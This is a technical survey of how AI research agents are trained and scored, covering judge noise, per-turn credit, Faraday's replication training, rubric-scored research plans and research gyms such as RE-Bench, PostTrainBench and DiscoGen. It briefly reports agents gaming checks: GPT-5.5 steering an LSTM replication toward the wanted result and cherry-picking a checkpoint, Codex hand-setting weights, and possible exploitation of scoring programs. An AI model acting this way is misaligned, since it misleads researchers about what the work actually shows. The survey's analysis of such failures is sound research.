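$$\text{noise share} = \frac{\sigma_n^2/m}{\sigma_q^2 + \sigma_n^2/m}$$

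If the variance of the judge's noise in a single grading equals the variance in the attempts' true quality, noise accounts for half of the variation in scores with one grading, a quarter with the average of three, and a ninth with the average of eight. The noise matters most when the attempts in a group are about equally good, because most of the differences between their scores may then come from the judge.

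Falck and colleagues measured this on 16 groups of eight attempts from the training run, scoring every attempt eight times with each judge. By this measure, three draws of the rubric judge were about as reliable as eight draws of the simpler judge. They settled on three draws for training, which triples the amount of grading. Averaging makes the ordering of attempts more consistent but doesn't change the judge's bias, so a biased ordering also becomes more consistent.

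### Giving credit to single turns

Basic GRPO gives every part of an attempt the same advantage, so a bad decision about the experiment in an hour-long replication counts no more than a command to list files. Du and colleagues could reward individual experiments because a grader scored each one, but the judge scores a replication only after seeing the whole attempt.

Falck and colleagues therefore also have the judge divide the credit among the agent's turns. If turn $k$ has $n_k$ tokens and weight $u_k$, they scale the weights so that

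$$\sum_k u_k\, n_k = \sum_k n_k$$

They average the weights over the three draws and multiply the advantage of every token in a turn by that turn's weight. This keeps the total the same and only moves credit between turns.

Suppose an attempt has three turns, of 100, 300 and 600 tokens, in which the agent plans the experiment, tells its coding tool what to build, and tidies the write-up. The judge gives these turns weights of 2, 4 and 1. The weighted total is 200 + 1,200 + 600 = 2,000, twice the number of tokens, so halving the weights to 1, 2 and 0.5 makes the total equal the number of tokens. If the attempt has an advantage of 0.4, each token in the first turn gets an advantage of 0.4, each in the second gets 0.8, and each in the third gets 0.2.

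With an advantage of −0.4, the same weights would give −0.4, −0.8 and −0.2. The weights can't change the sign, so training still makes a good decision in a poor attempt less likely, though less so if its weight is low. The method helps with poor attempts only if the judge puts the most weight on the turns that caused the failure. Falck and colleagues didn't compare the weights with human opinions about which turns mattered. They found that the judge put more weight on the early and middle parts of attempts, and on turns where Faraday handed work to its coding tool, which is where one would expect the important decisions to be.

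The weights seem to have helped keep training stable. When the team removed them late in training, the average reward collapsed after about 50 steps, while it kept rising in the run that still had them. An earlier method also used a judge to assign credit to turns, but with a different formula, and had negative results, so the details may matter. Falck and colleagues don't report a similar test of removing the averaging. They introduced both changes only at step 491 of 659, so the first three-quarters of training used a single draw of the judge and equal credit for every turn.

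## What do agents learn from replication and research-plan training?

Falck and colleagues used Replica and its judge to train Faraday, a 27-billion-parameter model that replicates figures by directing a much larger coding agent. Other groups have trained models to write research plans, which takes far less compute because the models run no experiments and a judge scores only the text.

### A small model in charge of a large one

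Faraday starts from Qwen3.6-27B. Its instructions describe it as a researcher and forbid it to write code. It reads the paper, decides which experiments to run, and delegates the programming to Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Codex doesn't see the task or Faraday's earlier reasoning, so Faraday has to tell Codex everything it needs, such as the time limit and which GPU is available. Faraday then reads a transcript of the work and can continue the session, start a new one, or run several sessions at once.

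For the first 382 updates, Codex ran on the cheaper GPT-5.4 mini and each attempt lasted 30 minutes. After that, it ran on GPT-5.5 and each attempt lasted an hour. By an outside estimate, GPT-5.5 has about 5 trillion parameters, roughly 185 times as many as Faraday.

Each update used eight attempts at each of ten tasks. The 659 updates made about 27 passes through the 242 training tasks, or more than 200 attempts at each figure.

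### Results on the tasks it practiced

Falck and colleagues report that Faraday beat both Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 on 73% of "in distribution" tasks, which are the 242 tasks Faraday was trained on. The comparison uses each agent's average score over eight attempts per task. Three equally good agents would each come first on about a third of the tasks, so the lead is large, but only Faraday had trained on them. Faraday beat both other agents on 60% of tasks from papers in other sciences, which it had not trained on.

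Comparing Faraday with the untrained Qwen model it started from is a cleaner test of training. Both versions used the same harness, with GPT-5.5 as the coding tool, and differed only in training, so the harness can't explain the improvement. The untrained model was the weakest of all the agents tested. It did worse than GPT-5.5 working alone, so its direction initially made GPT-5.5 less effective.

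Faraday's lead is also uneven across the five dimensions the judge scores. On the training tasks, it beat the other agents on the depth of its experiments, reproducing the paper's claim and the look of the figure, but it only about matched Claude on scientific integrity and faithfulness to the paper's method.

### What changed in its behavior

The team read the attempts where Faraday beat the best Claude and GPT-5.5 attempts by the widest margins. One task concerned the Darwin-Gödel Machine, a system that improves a coding agent by repeatedly changing its code and keeping an archive of the variants. The missing figure shows whether improvements found this way also help with other models, benchmarks and programming languages. Faraday ran the search, built an archive, and tested its best agent in the new settings. The competing attempt skipped the search and started from a hand-written agent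 that the search might have found.

Another figure shows LSTM networks that have learned to produce a rhythmic signal. Faraday's first network failed to learn. Codex then began setting the network's weights by hand, but Faraday stopped it and found a training procedure that worked. When GPT-5.5 worked alone and had the same problem, it used starting weights and extra training objectives to push the network toward the desired result, then picked a saved version that happened to show it.

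Both examples are about faithfulness to the method, where Faraday and Claude were about equal over the whole training set. They are the most striking cases, and a third example is probably closer to the typical difference. It comes from a paper about a system that automates research from start to finish, and the missing figure tests the part that reviews papers. Faraday reviewed several times as many papers as the GPT-5.5 attempt and ran five rounds of self-criticism instead of one. Much of what Faraday learned may be to do more of the experiment before stopping.

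### Could a better prompt do the same?

If the lead comes from habits like these, telling GPT-5.5 about them might be enough to close it. Falck and colleagues tried this with 24 rounds of automatic prompt optimization. In each round, GPT-5.5 made eight attempts at each of ten training tasks, and Claude Opus 4.8 then rewrote the prompt based on all the attempts so far and the judge's comments.

The final prompt describes the problems accurately. It includes instructions to train the real mechanism, never to replace it with a hand-built version, and to use the whole hour. It also describes how agents ignored the last rule more than any other and kept submitting with more than 40 minutes left. But GPT-5.5 scored hardly any better with it than with the original prompt.

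This is decent evidence that the habits are hard to teach through instructions, although the 24 rounds of prompt optimization used only 1,920 attempts, compared with about 53,000 in Faraday's training. The team also optimized a prompt only for GPT-5.5 working alone. They don't report how well GPT-5.5 or Claude would direct a separate coding agent, as Faraday does. That comparison would show whether a stronger model needs the training.

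Faraday depends heavily on its coding tool. When the team trained the same Qwen model to write its own code, it scored lower than Faraday after the same number of updates, even though it had 60 minutes per attempt and Faraday had 30 at that stage. Its training collapsed after about 300 updates. Faraday's scores therefore measure a 27-billion-parameter model and GPT-5.5 working together. However, Faraday's skill at directing a coding tool does not seem to be tied to one tool, because a version trained only with GPT-5.4 mini did better on the test tasks as soon as the team gave it GPT-5.5.

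### Would people agree that Faraday is better?

The same kind of judge rewarded Faraday in training and compared the agents afterward, so Faraday may have learned to do what the judge overrates and then received credit for it. The failed prompt optimization is weak evidence against this, because Claude could read the judge's comments, and any easy way to please the judge would probably have ended up in the prompt.

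The blind ranking study is a limited independent check. Its eleven raters put Faraday first in 29 of 41 rankings, preferring it to Claude in 80% and to GPT-5.5 in 88%, but the team only used cases where the judge already clearly favored Faraday. Selecting cases this way picks out attempts that the judge overrates as well as attempts that are really better. Falck and colleagues say the study can't show whether people prefer Faraday on average. Of the 29 tasks in the study, 18 were also training tasks.

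Four of Faraday's replications received mixed comments from the original papers' authors. They praised a well-designed toy task and an implementation that followed the paper's equation closely, but found a test problem that was probably too easy, a bad passage in a write-up, and needlessly convoluted code.

### Training on plans that nobody carries out

Replication training requires an experiment for every attempt, and in fields such as medicine, trial and error is often slow and unethical. In *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards*, Goel, Hazra and colleagues (2025) instead train a model to write research plans of up to 750 words. They compare this to an apprenticeship in which an adviser sets a goal and criticizes the student's plan before any work begins. A human still decides which goals are new or worth pursuing.

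The goals and rubrics come from published papers. For each paper, a language model picks out up to three insights the work relied on. It then describes the researchers' situation before each insight, which becomes the goal, and lists 15 features a good plan must have. A second model cuts the list to ten and keeps the best of the candidate goals. This produced 6,872 training goals in machine learning alone, 28 times the number of training tasks in Replica.

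In one example, the goal is to find a way to improve the documentation of software tools so that language models can use the tools better. The process has to be automatic, work for many tools and keep up as the tools change. About half of the criteria repeat these requirements. The others cover things the goal leaves out, such as trying a wide range of uses for each tool and deciding when to stop revising.

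A frozen copy of the untrained model does the grading. It sees the rubric, which the model being trained does not, and this makes judging a plan easier than writing one. For each criterion, it checks the relevant part of the plan against seven general guidelines, for example that the solution is specific, justified and not needlessly expensive. The criterion counts as satisfied only if the grader finds no violation. The reward is

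$$r = \frac{\text{criteria satisfied}}{\text{criteria in the rubric}} - \mathbf{1}\{\text{format violation}\}$$

A plan that satisfies six of ten criteria earns 0.6. If it is too long, the last term subtracts a full point, so it earns −0.4. Without this limit, plans became much longer, since a longer plan is likely to touch on more criteria.

### What the experts saw

The team trained Qwen3-30B with GRPO and asked 25 machine-learning experts to compare its plans with those of the untrained model. Three experts compared the plans for each of 100 goals, with 45 minutes for each comparison. Unlike in the Faraday study, the team did not choose cases by the judge's score.

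| Question | Experts who preferred the trained model |
|---|---|
| Meets the requirements of the goal | 77.1% |
| Likely to lead to better results | 73.4% |
| Sounder investigation | 72.5% |
| More useful overall | 70.0% |
| Clearer to carry out | 43.7% |
| More feasible, with less needless complexity | 36.4% |

The average overall score rose from 7.31 to 7.89 out of 10. The experts also judged that 84% of the criteria in the automatic rubrics were necessary for a good plan, so the rubrics seem reasonable.

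The low score for feasibility matches a weakness in the grader, which was a copy of the model being trained. During training, the grader scored the plans as more and more economical, while a stronger model, Claude Sonnet 4, scored them as less so. After about 120 updates, the grader's total scores kept rising, but Claude's no longer rose with them, and the plans accumulated unnecessary detail. Goel and colleagues therefore used the version from update 100. They could do this because they had a stronger model to check the grader against, which a developer training the strongest available model would not have.

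For medicine and other sciences, the evidence comes only from a jury of three language models. The paper reports relative gains of 12–22% in its summary and 10–15% in its main results. The jury agreed modestly with the experts on machine-learning plans, with a Cohen's κ of 0.297, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. By the jury's scores, a model trained on medical goals also improved on the other fields, and it did better on general preprints than the model trained on preprints. The training therefore probably teaches what a thorough plan looks like more than it teaches any particular science. The team suggests that the training may be drawing out abilities the model already had.

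A smaller experiment shows that rubric scores can differ widely from scientific merit. Summaries of what the papers had done satisfied only 24.1% of the criteria, because the model that wrote them left out important details. Plans from a trained 4-billion-parameter model satisfied 29.7%. These plans were described more completely, although, unlike the published ideas, they had not been tried. Supervised fine-tuning on the summaries instead lowered the small model's score from 12.0% to 3.4%.

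### Keeping the answer out of the question

Criteria that repeat the goal are easy to satisfy by paraphrasing it. Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026) call this criterion leakage in *PaperGym*. In their test, a language model judged that 31.29% of the criteria in the machine-learning set of Goel and colleagues could be inferred from the question alone. Some of this is deliberate, because following stated constraints is part of good planning and the untrained model often failed to do it, but it makes part of the reward easy to earn.

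PaperGym builds a question from each paper's goal and background and a reference answer from its method and experimental design, leaving out the results. A model then writes one set of criteria from the question alone and another from the question and answer together, and the ten most important criteria are kept. In the resulting 20,000 tasks, leakage falls to 3.73%. About 64% of the criteria concern the method and 36% the experiments.

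Training uses the rubric twice. In the first stage, the model writes a plan $\hat{y}$ for question $x$. The same model then reads that plan with the rubric $\mathcal{R}$ in view, and at each point gives its own probabilities for the next token. Training reduces the difference $D$ between the two sets of probabilities:

$$\mathcal{L} = \frac{1}{|\hat{y}|}\sum_{n} D\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x, \mathcal{R}, \hat{y}_{<n}),\; \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x, \hat{y}_{<n})\big)$$

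Only the version without the rubric changes, so the model learns to write as if it had seen the criteria. This gives it guidance on every token, where GRPO has a single number for the whole plan. The second stage is GRPO with the reward

$$r = 0.7\, r_{\text{specific}} + 0.3\, r_{\text{general}}$$

where the two parts are the shares of task-specific and general criteria that the plan satisfies. A plan that meets 40% of the specific criteria and 80% of the general ones earns 0.28 + 0.24 = 0.52.

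Wang and colleagues trained three Qwen3 models on the computer-science tasks, about half of the collection. These are average scores out of 100 on five benchmarks:

| Model | Untrained | Supervised fine-tuning | First stage only | GRPO only | Both stages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7 billion | 22.2 | 23.1 | 25.3 | 22.5 | 27.8 |
| 4 billion | 29.7 | 30.3 | 32.1 | 31.8 | 34.8 |
| 8 billion | 33.7 | 32.8 | 35.8 | 35.9 | 38.6 |

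The gains of about five points are consistent, but all of the scores come from DeepSeek-V4-Flash, which also wrote PaperGym's criteria. In a separate comparison, a language-model judge chose among plans from three versions of the smallest model. It preferred plans from the version trained on PaperGym 58.1% of the time, from the version trained on another rubric collection 28.2%, and from the untrained version 13.7%. The plans were for goals from Goel and colleagues' machine-learning set, on which the best version of this model scores below 9 out of 100, so the judge was mostly choosing among weak plans.

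### What each kind of judge can check

A reader can tell whether a plan respects the constraints, includes a fair comparison and explains its steps, but it is much harder to tell whether the method will work. In the LSTM replication, the important decision came after the first network had failed to learn, and a model that only writes plans never reaches that point. Replica's judge can assess such a decision because it has the code and the record of the attempt. It can also catch an agent that describes a search but never runs it, which a judge that sees only plans can't detect.

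But Replica's judge checks whether the agent faithfully tested a published claim, so it has no comparable standard for an idea that no paper has tested. Plan rubrics have a related problem, because they are based on what one research team happened to do. The tool-documentation rubric requires a trial-and-error method, so a plan that derived the documentation from each tool's source code would lose a mark even if it worked better.

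Reducing leakage may make this worse. The harder a criterion is to infer from the question, the more likely it is to reflect a choice specific to that paper. An ablation by Wang and colleagues provides weak evidence for this. With only the first training stage, the smallest model scored 13.2 on proposing methods when its criteria came from the question alone, and 12.3 when the model writing the criteria had also seen the paper's answer. Combining both sets gave the best result, 14.2, so the paper's answer still helped.

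Neither kind of reward depends on whether a new idea is true. Nobody carried out the trained model's plans to check whether the experts who expected better results from them were right. Goel and colleagues agreed that running the experiments would be the ideal test, but they considered it infeasible for most of science and noted that agents still struggled to run experiments in machine learning.

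## What do open research gyms ask for, and how do they score it?

In a research gym, the agent carries out its idea, so no judge has to predict whether it will work. The designer chooses the question, the metric and usually the data, and often supplies a baseline, which is a working solution for the agent to improve on. The agent gets limited compute and picks its own method. The designer also decides how to score each improvement, so the same result can get very different scores in different gyms.

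### What the agent starts with

*MLGym* (Nathani, Madaan and colleagues, 2025) adapts a standard software interface for reinforcement learning to machine-learning research and includes 13 tasks. In one task, the agent gets a program that sorts small photographs into ten categories with 49.7% accuracy. The agent can change anything in the program, including the network and the training procedure. It can read the scoring script but not edit it. It has 50 actions, and a time limit on training keeps it from simply using a much bigger network. The agent can run a validate command as often as it wants to see its score on the test set, so it could fit its solution to the test data.

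Other MLGym tasks involve training a language model, speeding up a logic solver and writing strategies for repeated games. The agent can read its opponent's code, so the games mostly test whether it can understand and exploit a program. Nathani and colleagues describe six levels of research ability, from reproducing a paper (level 0) to pursuing a long-term research agenda (level 5). They place their tasks at level 1, which means improving a baseline that isn't state of the art.

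RE-Bench is a set of seven research-engineering tasks from METR, an organization that measures what AI agents can do. The tasks can require up to eight high-end GPUs. METR also gave them to human experts so it could compare the experts with agents that had the same amount of time.

*ResearchGym* (Garikaparthi, Patwardhan and Cohan, 2026) builds its tasks from papers that received special recognition at major conferences in 2025. It keeps each paper's datasets, baselines and scoring scripts but removes the paper's proposed method, and the agent has to come up with its own. One task comes from a paper that improved how language models split materials-science text into tokens. The agent has 12 hours and $10 of model use to beat the earlier tokenizers on 12 sub-tasks.

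These environments come from five papers, with 39 sub-tasks in total. A language model and simple filters reduced 1,387 papers to the 90 that had public code, objective metrics and modest hardware needs, and people picked the five from those. To check each environment, the team put the missing method back and confirmed that it came close to the published scores. This is a much stronger check than the one in the OpenMLE-Gym pipeline.

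*AIRS-Bench* (Lupidi, Gauri and colleagues, 2026) is a set of 20 tasks from state-of-the-art papers in areas such as language modeling, mathematics and bioinformatics. Agents get no baseline code to build on. In the experiments in *AI Research Preference Models* (2026), an agent working on these tasks gets training data, test inputs and 24 hours with one H200 GPU.

*PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on post-training, the stage that turns a base model, which only continues text, into a useful assistant. The agent gets a base model, a benchmark to improve on, internet access and ten hours with one H100 GPU. It has to write all the code and even find or create the training data. Four small base models and seven benchmarks make 28 combinations. The benchmarks cover mathematics, coding, science questions, function calling, creative writing and health advice. The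 agent may not train on the benchmark's test data or hand in a different model. A judge gives any attempt that breaks these rules the base model's score.

In one attempt, Claude Opus 4.5 trained Gemma-3-4B to write short Python functions. Before training, Gemma solved none of the 20 problems it tried. The agent gathered about 203,000 examples and started a training run that would have taken almost 15 hours, but the run timed out after nearly six. With just under four hours left, the agent cut the data to 20,000 examples, and the trained model scored 28.7%. A final run with up to 30,000 examples reached 37.3%. Much of the difficulty in this attempt was choosing an experiment that would finish in time.

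### What is an improvement worth?

RE-Bench gives the starting solution a score of 0 and a reference solution a score of 1. Every other result gets its share of the gap between them:

$$s = \frac{x - x_{\text{start}}}{x_{\text{ref}} - x_{\text{start}}}$$

If the starting solution has an accuracy of 60%, the reference 80% and the agent 70%, the agent scores 0.5. *MLRC-Bench*, a set of seven research competitions, also scores the share of the gap that the agent closes, but its reference is the top human participant. ResearchGym instead divides the agent's result by the published one, which here gives 70/80, or about 0.88. With this method, an agent that handed in the starting solution unchanged would score 0.75.

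The scale in AIRS-Bench runs from the worst score to the published best. The results in *AIRA_2* (2026), which describes a research agent, fit a scale based on the logarithm of the remaining error. For a metric with a perfect score of 1, this is

$$s = \frac{\log(1-x_{\text{worst}}) - \log(1-x)}{\log(1-x_{\text{worst}}) - \log(1-x_{\text{ref}})}$$

On a code-generation task, the published best is 0.187 and the agent's best run reached 0.281. With a worst score of 0, the formula gives 1.594, which matches the 159.4 in the results, where scores are multiplied by 100. Halving the error always adds the same amount to the score, so going from 98% to 99% adds as much as going from 60% to 80%, and a perfect result would score infinity.

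The reference solution matters on all three scales. Suppose the same agent still improves accuracy from 60% to 70%, but the published method had reached 90% instead of 80%:

| Scale | Result that earns 0 | Score if the reference is 80% | Score if the reference is 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the gap (RE-Bench, MLRC-Bench) | starting solution, 60% | 0.50 | 0.33 |
| Fraction of the reference (ResearchGym) | 0% | 0.88 | 0.78 |
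| Logarithm of the error (AIRS-Bench) | worst score, here 60% | 0.42 | 0.21 |

The agent's work is identical in both columns, but the stronger reference lowers its score by a third on the first scale and by half on the last. An average over many tasks therefore depends on how hard someone worked on each reference solution. An agent can most easily score above 1 on tasks with weak references.

The reference often matters less for GRPO training than for reporting, because changing it on either of the first two scales only rescales the rewards. But the reward for a crash still matters, as it did with Frontis-MA1's score ranges. If a crash earns 0, the gap scale gives it the same reward as submitting the starting solution, while ResearchGym's scale gives the two very different rewards.

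PostTrainBench provides a real example of how much the starting point can matter. Rank and colleagues average an agent's scores on the seven benchmarks with weights of

$$w_i = \frac{1}{s_i^{\text{instruct}} - s_i^{\text{base}}}$$

scaled to add up to 1. Here $s_i^{\text{base}}$ is the base models' average score on benchmark $i$, and $s_i^{\text{instruct}}$ is the average for the versions that their developers post-trained. Dividing by the gap in this way has the same effect as averaging the agent's share of the gap over the benchmarks. The weighted averages are 7.5% for the base models, 23.2% for the best agent and 51.1% for the developers' versions, so the agent closed (23.2 − 7.5) / (51.1 − 7.5), or 36%, of the gap.

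But the base models reach 18.1% without any training if the prompt contains a few worked examples and leaves out the chat format. From that baseline, the agent closed only 15% of the gap. Much of the apparent gain comes from teaching the model to answer in the required format. On a set of multiple-choice science questions, for example, the base models score 8.5%, although random guessing would give 25%. The best agent raised the score to 25.5%, which is no better than guessing but counts as closing 61% of the gap.

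### Scoring agents against one another

MLGym has no reference solutions. Nathani and colleagues compare each agent with the best agent tested on the same task. The ratio $r_{t,m}$ for agent $m$ on task $t$ is the best agent's score divided by the agent's own, or the reverse if lower scores are better, so the best agent has a ratio of 1. An agent that fails or doesn't beat the baseline gets a ratio 5% worse than the baseline's. The performance profile is the share of tasks on which the agent comes within a given distance $\tau$ of the best:

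$$\rho_m(\tau) = \frac{1}{|T|}\,\Big|\{t \in T : \log_{10} r_{t,m} \le \tau\}\Big|$$

Here $T$ is the set of tasks. The final score, AUP, is the area under this curve up to a limit $\tau_{\max}$ at which every agent's curve has reached 1:

$$\text{AUP}_m = \int_0^{\tau_{\max}} \rho_m(\tau)\,d\tau = \tau_{\max} - \frac{1}{|T|}\sum_{t} \log_{10} r_{t,m}$$

The paper prints the lower limit as 1, but its scores fit a lower limit of 0. The right-hand side shows that AUP is a constant minus the agent's average distance from the best, on a logarithmic scale. In the photograph task, the best agent had an accuracy of 0.895 and GPT-4o had 0.733, so GPT-4o's ratio is 1.22 and its distance is 0.087.

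Ratios work badly for metrics that can be close to zero. In Colonel Blotto, a game about dividing troops among battlefields, o1-preview averaged 0.248 and GPT-4o averaged 0.047. This ratio of more than five accounts for over a third of the difference between their AUP scores (1.150 and 1.000), although the game is only one of 13 tasks. Ratios also depend on how the designer defines the metric. Going from 90% to 99% improves accuracy by a factor of 1.1 but reduces the error rate by a factor of ten.

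### How well do agents do?

The MLGym results are historical because all five models date from 2024. The models usually beat the baselines, mostly by finding better settings, but Nathani and colleagues saw no new algorithms or major improvements from them. In *MLRC-Bench*, the best agent ran on an experimental Gemini model from December 2024 and closed 9.3% of the gap to the top human.

In METR's comparison on RE-Bench, also from 2024, the best agents scored four times as high as human experts when both had two hours in total, according to Nathani and colleagues' summary. The humans gained more from extra time. They were slightly ahead with eight hours and scored twice as high as the agents with 32. The factor of four depends on which starting solution is scored as zero. If the scores were 0.4 and 0.1, for example, a starting solution half a point lower would make them 0.9 and 0.6, and the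 agents would score only 1.5 times as high. The change in who was ahead doesn't depend on this choice.

Agents have since improved a lot on these tasks. Stanford AIMS Lab's *RE-Bench*, a table of success rates compiled from METR's published logs, lists 0% for GPT-4o, 38% for GPT-5, 62% for Claude Opus 4.5 and 97% for Claude Opus 4.6. These figures count each attempt as a success or a failure, so they can't be compared with the scaled scores from 2024. Some successes may also come from exploiting the scoring program. Still, once a model nearly always succeeds on these seven tasks, they are not much use for measuring further progress or for training models that good.

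ResearchGym was much harder for the models of late 2025. An agent running on GPT-5 made three attempts at each of the five tasks and beat the baselines in only one of the 15. That attempt, on a task about explaining predictions from time series, also did better than the published method. The agent completed 26.5% of the sub-tasks on average, and its progress leveled off after about nine hours. Garikaparthi and colleagues report that the agents managed their time badly and were overconfident in weak ideas. Claude Code with Opus 4.5 and Codex with GPT-5.2 were similarly unreliable.

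The team chose papers from 2025 because they probably appeared after the tested models' training data ended. This protection weakens over time because newer models may well have been trained on the papers and could reproduce the missing methods from memory.

The research agent in *AIRA_2* beat the published best on several AIRS-Bench tasks in March 2026. It did so in all three runs on code generation and all four runs on a test of what pronouns refer to, where the published best was 96.2%. It failed in all three runs on finding relevant code. At least one run of the pronoun test got a perfect score, which *AIRA_2* says usually results from an unfair solution. Results above the published best therefore need checking before anyone counts them as discoveries.

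PostTrainBench scores rose quickly over half a year. Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, scored 9.9%, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 17.1% two months later, and Claude Opus 4.6 led in March 2026 with 23.2%. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 21.6% and GPT-5.2 scored 21.4%. These scores are too close to Opus 4.6's to rank the models firmly, given standard deviations of 1 to 2.5 points. Newer models may score higher. Scores also depend heavily on the harness. GPT-5.1 Codex Max scored 19.7% in OpenAI's own harness and 7.7% in an open-source one.

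Agents did best on function calling, in which a model turns a request into a correctly written command. GPT-5.1 Codex Max got Gemma-3-4B to 89% on this benchmark, while Google's post-trained version scores 67%. But Google was training a general assistant, whereas the agent could give up every other ability to improve this one. Function calling also accounts for more than a third of the best agent's total gain over the base models. On creative writing and competition mathematics, agents closed only about a tenth of the gap. The results suggest that agents are good at improving a narrow metric with a clear target, which is what a gym rewards, but they don't show that agents can post-train a generally useful model.

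### Making enough tasks to train on

Most of these gyms have served only as tests. Nathani and colleagues designed MLGym to allow reinforcement learning, but their own experiments compare existing models. The RE-Bench, ResearchGym and PostTrainBench results above also come from models that didn't train on the tasks. Cost is one obstacle. A GRPO group of eight attempts at a single PostTrainBench combination would take up to 80 hours of H100 time, or $200 to $240 at the prices that Rank and colleagues assume. Another is that five, seven or 13 tasks are too few, since a model could learn their solutions instead of learning to do research.

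*ML-AutoResearch* generates tasks in MLGym's format. Its pipeline started with 1,000 topics, found datasets for 914 of them (some topics don't need one), and produced 555 tasks that ran from start to finish. GPT-5 then attempted each task up to 256 times, but never beat the baseline on 195 of them. The team used about 17,000 of the better attempts to train smaller models by supervised fine-tuning, with no reinforcement learning.

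On the original 13 MLGym tasks, this raised the AUP of an 8-billion-parameter model from 0.892 to 0.973, which the team reports as a 9.1% gain. That percentage means little because it depends on the constant $\tau_{\max}$. If the team computed AUP as Nathani and colleagues did, the 0.081 increase is equivalent to scoring about 21% better on every task. The increase is slightly less than two standard errors. The smaller gains for the 4-billion and 14-billion models are more certain because their scores varied less between runs.

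*Procedural Generation of Algorithm Discovery Tasks in Machine Learning* (Goldie, Wang and colleagues, 2026) introduces DiscoGen, a generator that instead builds tasks from interchangeable parts, across 14 areas of machine learning. The team divided the code for each area into components, such as the network, the optimizer and the loss function (the quantity that training reduces). In each task, the agent rewrites some components and the others stay fixed. The agent develops its algorithm on one group of datasets and gets its final score on another group that it never sees.

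In one DiscoGen task, the agent has to write the loss function and the network for a reinforcement-learning algorithm. It can test them in two simulated environments, Ant and Freeway, but the final score comes from two others, Pusher and Craftax. DiscoGen creates the files for the final test only after the agent has finished. Goldie and colleagues argue that gyms such as MLGym and MLE-bench test a method on the same problem the agent developed it for, so a high score there doesn't show that the method would work on others.

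An area with $m$ components, $d$ datasets and $b$ versions of the underlying code has

$$N = 2 \cdot 3 \cdot b \cdot (2^m - 1)\,(3^d - 2^{d+1} + 1)$$

possible tasks. The 2 is for starting with empty components or working ones, and the 3 is for aiming at performance, speed or energy use. The agent can have any set of components to rewrite except the empty set, which gives $2^m - 1$. Each dataset is for development, for the final test or unused, which gives $3^d$ combinations. Of these, $2^d$ have no development data and another $2^d$ have no test data, and the formula adds 1 because the case with neither counts twice. Image classification has four components, nine datasets and one version of the code, so the number is 6 × 15 × 18,660 = 1,679,400.

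The 14 areas contain about 99 billion tasks in total, but this number greatly overstates their variety. One area, multi-agent reinforcement learning, accounts for 98% of the tasks, mainly because it has 17 datasets to combine. The tasks use only 60 components and 97 datasets altogether, so many are nearly the same. Goldie and colleagues recommend picking an area first and then a task within it, to avoid concentrating on one area. They also found that the ranking of models varied a lot between tasks, with an average correlation of about 0.4. But they measured this on selected tasks, most of which have the agent rewrite a single component, and two random tasks from the same area would probably be more alike.

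The tasks are hard for the three open models the team tested. The standard components the team supplies for comparison did better overall than any of the models' versions. The best model, DeepSeek-V3.2, produced a working solution in 71.3% of attempts when it had to write one component, but in only 40.5% when it had to write all of them. Designers can therefore make a task easier or harder by changing the number of components the model must write, which should help them avoid groups of attempts that all fail.

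Goldie and colleagues propose reinforcement learning on these tasks as future work. Their experiment tuned the agent's prompt, not the model's weights. Claude Sonnet 4.5 rewrote the prompt 30 times, based on DeepSeek-V3.2's results on 1, 5, 10 or 30 different tasks. They compared the four final prompts using Elo ratings, where a larger lead means a higher chance of winning. On new tasks from the same areas, final-test ratings rose steadily with the number of tasks, from 965 to 1,067, a lead that means winning about 64% of comparisons. In areas left out of the tuning, the rating rose from 983 to 1,024, which means winning about 56% of comparisons, and the margins of error overlap. Ratings on the development datasets did not rise steadily, so scoring agents only on those datasets would have missed the benefit of tuning on more varied tasks.

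## What happens when agents are trained on the results of research experiments?

Most research gyms have only been used to test existing models. In *Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research*, Si, Yang and colleagues (2026) instead trained a model on the results of real experiments in language-model research. The model's ideas improved on average, but its best ideas did not.

### From an idea to a score

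The team separated proposing ideas from testing them. One language model, the ideator, describes an idea and the code changes it needs, and training changes only this model. An automated executor has another model write ten versions of the code change in parallel, with up to two chances to revise any version that doesn't fit the existing code. The executor then takes the first version that fits, finds free GPUs, runs the experiment and returns the score.

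In the pretraining problem, the starting code trains a 124-million-parameter language model on web text. The ideator has to suggest changes that lower the validation loss, which measures how badly the model predicts text it hasn't seen. Each experiment trains the model for 25 minutes on eight GPUs, and the reward is one divided by the loss.

In the post-training problem, the starting code uses GRPO to train a 1.5-billion-parameter model to solve math problems. The reward is the highest validation accuracy the model reaches within a fixed time. In both problems, an idea gets a reward of 0 if its code fails.

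### Search with frozen models

Si and colleagues first ran an evolutionary search without changing the models. Claude Opus 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 each proposed ideas and wrote the code for them over ten rounds. Each round had 50 ideas for post-training and 80 for pretraining. After the first round, the prompts included earlier ideas. At first, half of the new ideas had to build on earlier successes and half had to differ from what the model had tried. The share building on successes grew over time.

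| | Starting code | Best result of the search | Best human result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Post-training: accuracy | 48.0% | 69.4% | 68.8% |
| Pretraining: time to reach a target loss | 35.9 minutes | 19.7 minutes | 2.1 minutes |

The human result for post-training comes from a student in a Stanford course, and the one for pretraining comes from a public speed competition. The 69.4% is the best score from about 500 ideas tested on the same validation set, so it is probably a little too high, and its lead over the student's result means little. But luck can't plausibly explain a gain of 21 points.

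Claude Sonnet 4.5 found the best post-training method in the third round. It removed two parts of GRPO that limit and reweight updates, then tuned the settings. Claude Opus 4.5 got the best pretraining result by combining several changes to the network with tuning and checkpoint averaging. It was the only model that clearly kept improving with more rounds.

### Reinforcement learning on the same problems

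The reinforcement-learning experiment used GRPO to train the ideator, Qwen3-30B. The prompt was the same every time and contained the starting code. Each update compared 256 ideas for post-training or 128 for pretraining. Each pretraining idea needs eight GPUs, so testing all 128 at once took 1,024.

The average post-training reward rose from 0.253 to 0.343 over 40 epochs, and the average pretraining reward rose from 0.194 to 0.246 over 68 epochs. The best reward in each group went up and down without a clear trend.

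The ideas also became much less varied. At the start of pretraining, 51 of the 128 ideas made one of two simple changes, either replacing one normalization method with another or averaging saved versions of the network. By the end, 119 did. The model's reasoning before each idea became shorter too.

This comparison between search and reinforcement learning is unfair. The search used stronger models and showed them earlier results, while Qwen started from the same prompt each time. But Qwen tried about 8,700 pretraining ideas, compared with 800 in each search.

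### Why the average can rise without the best

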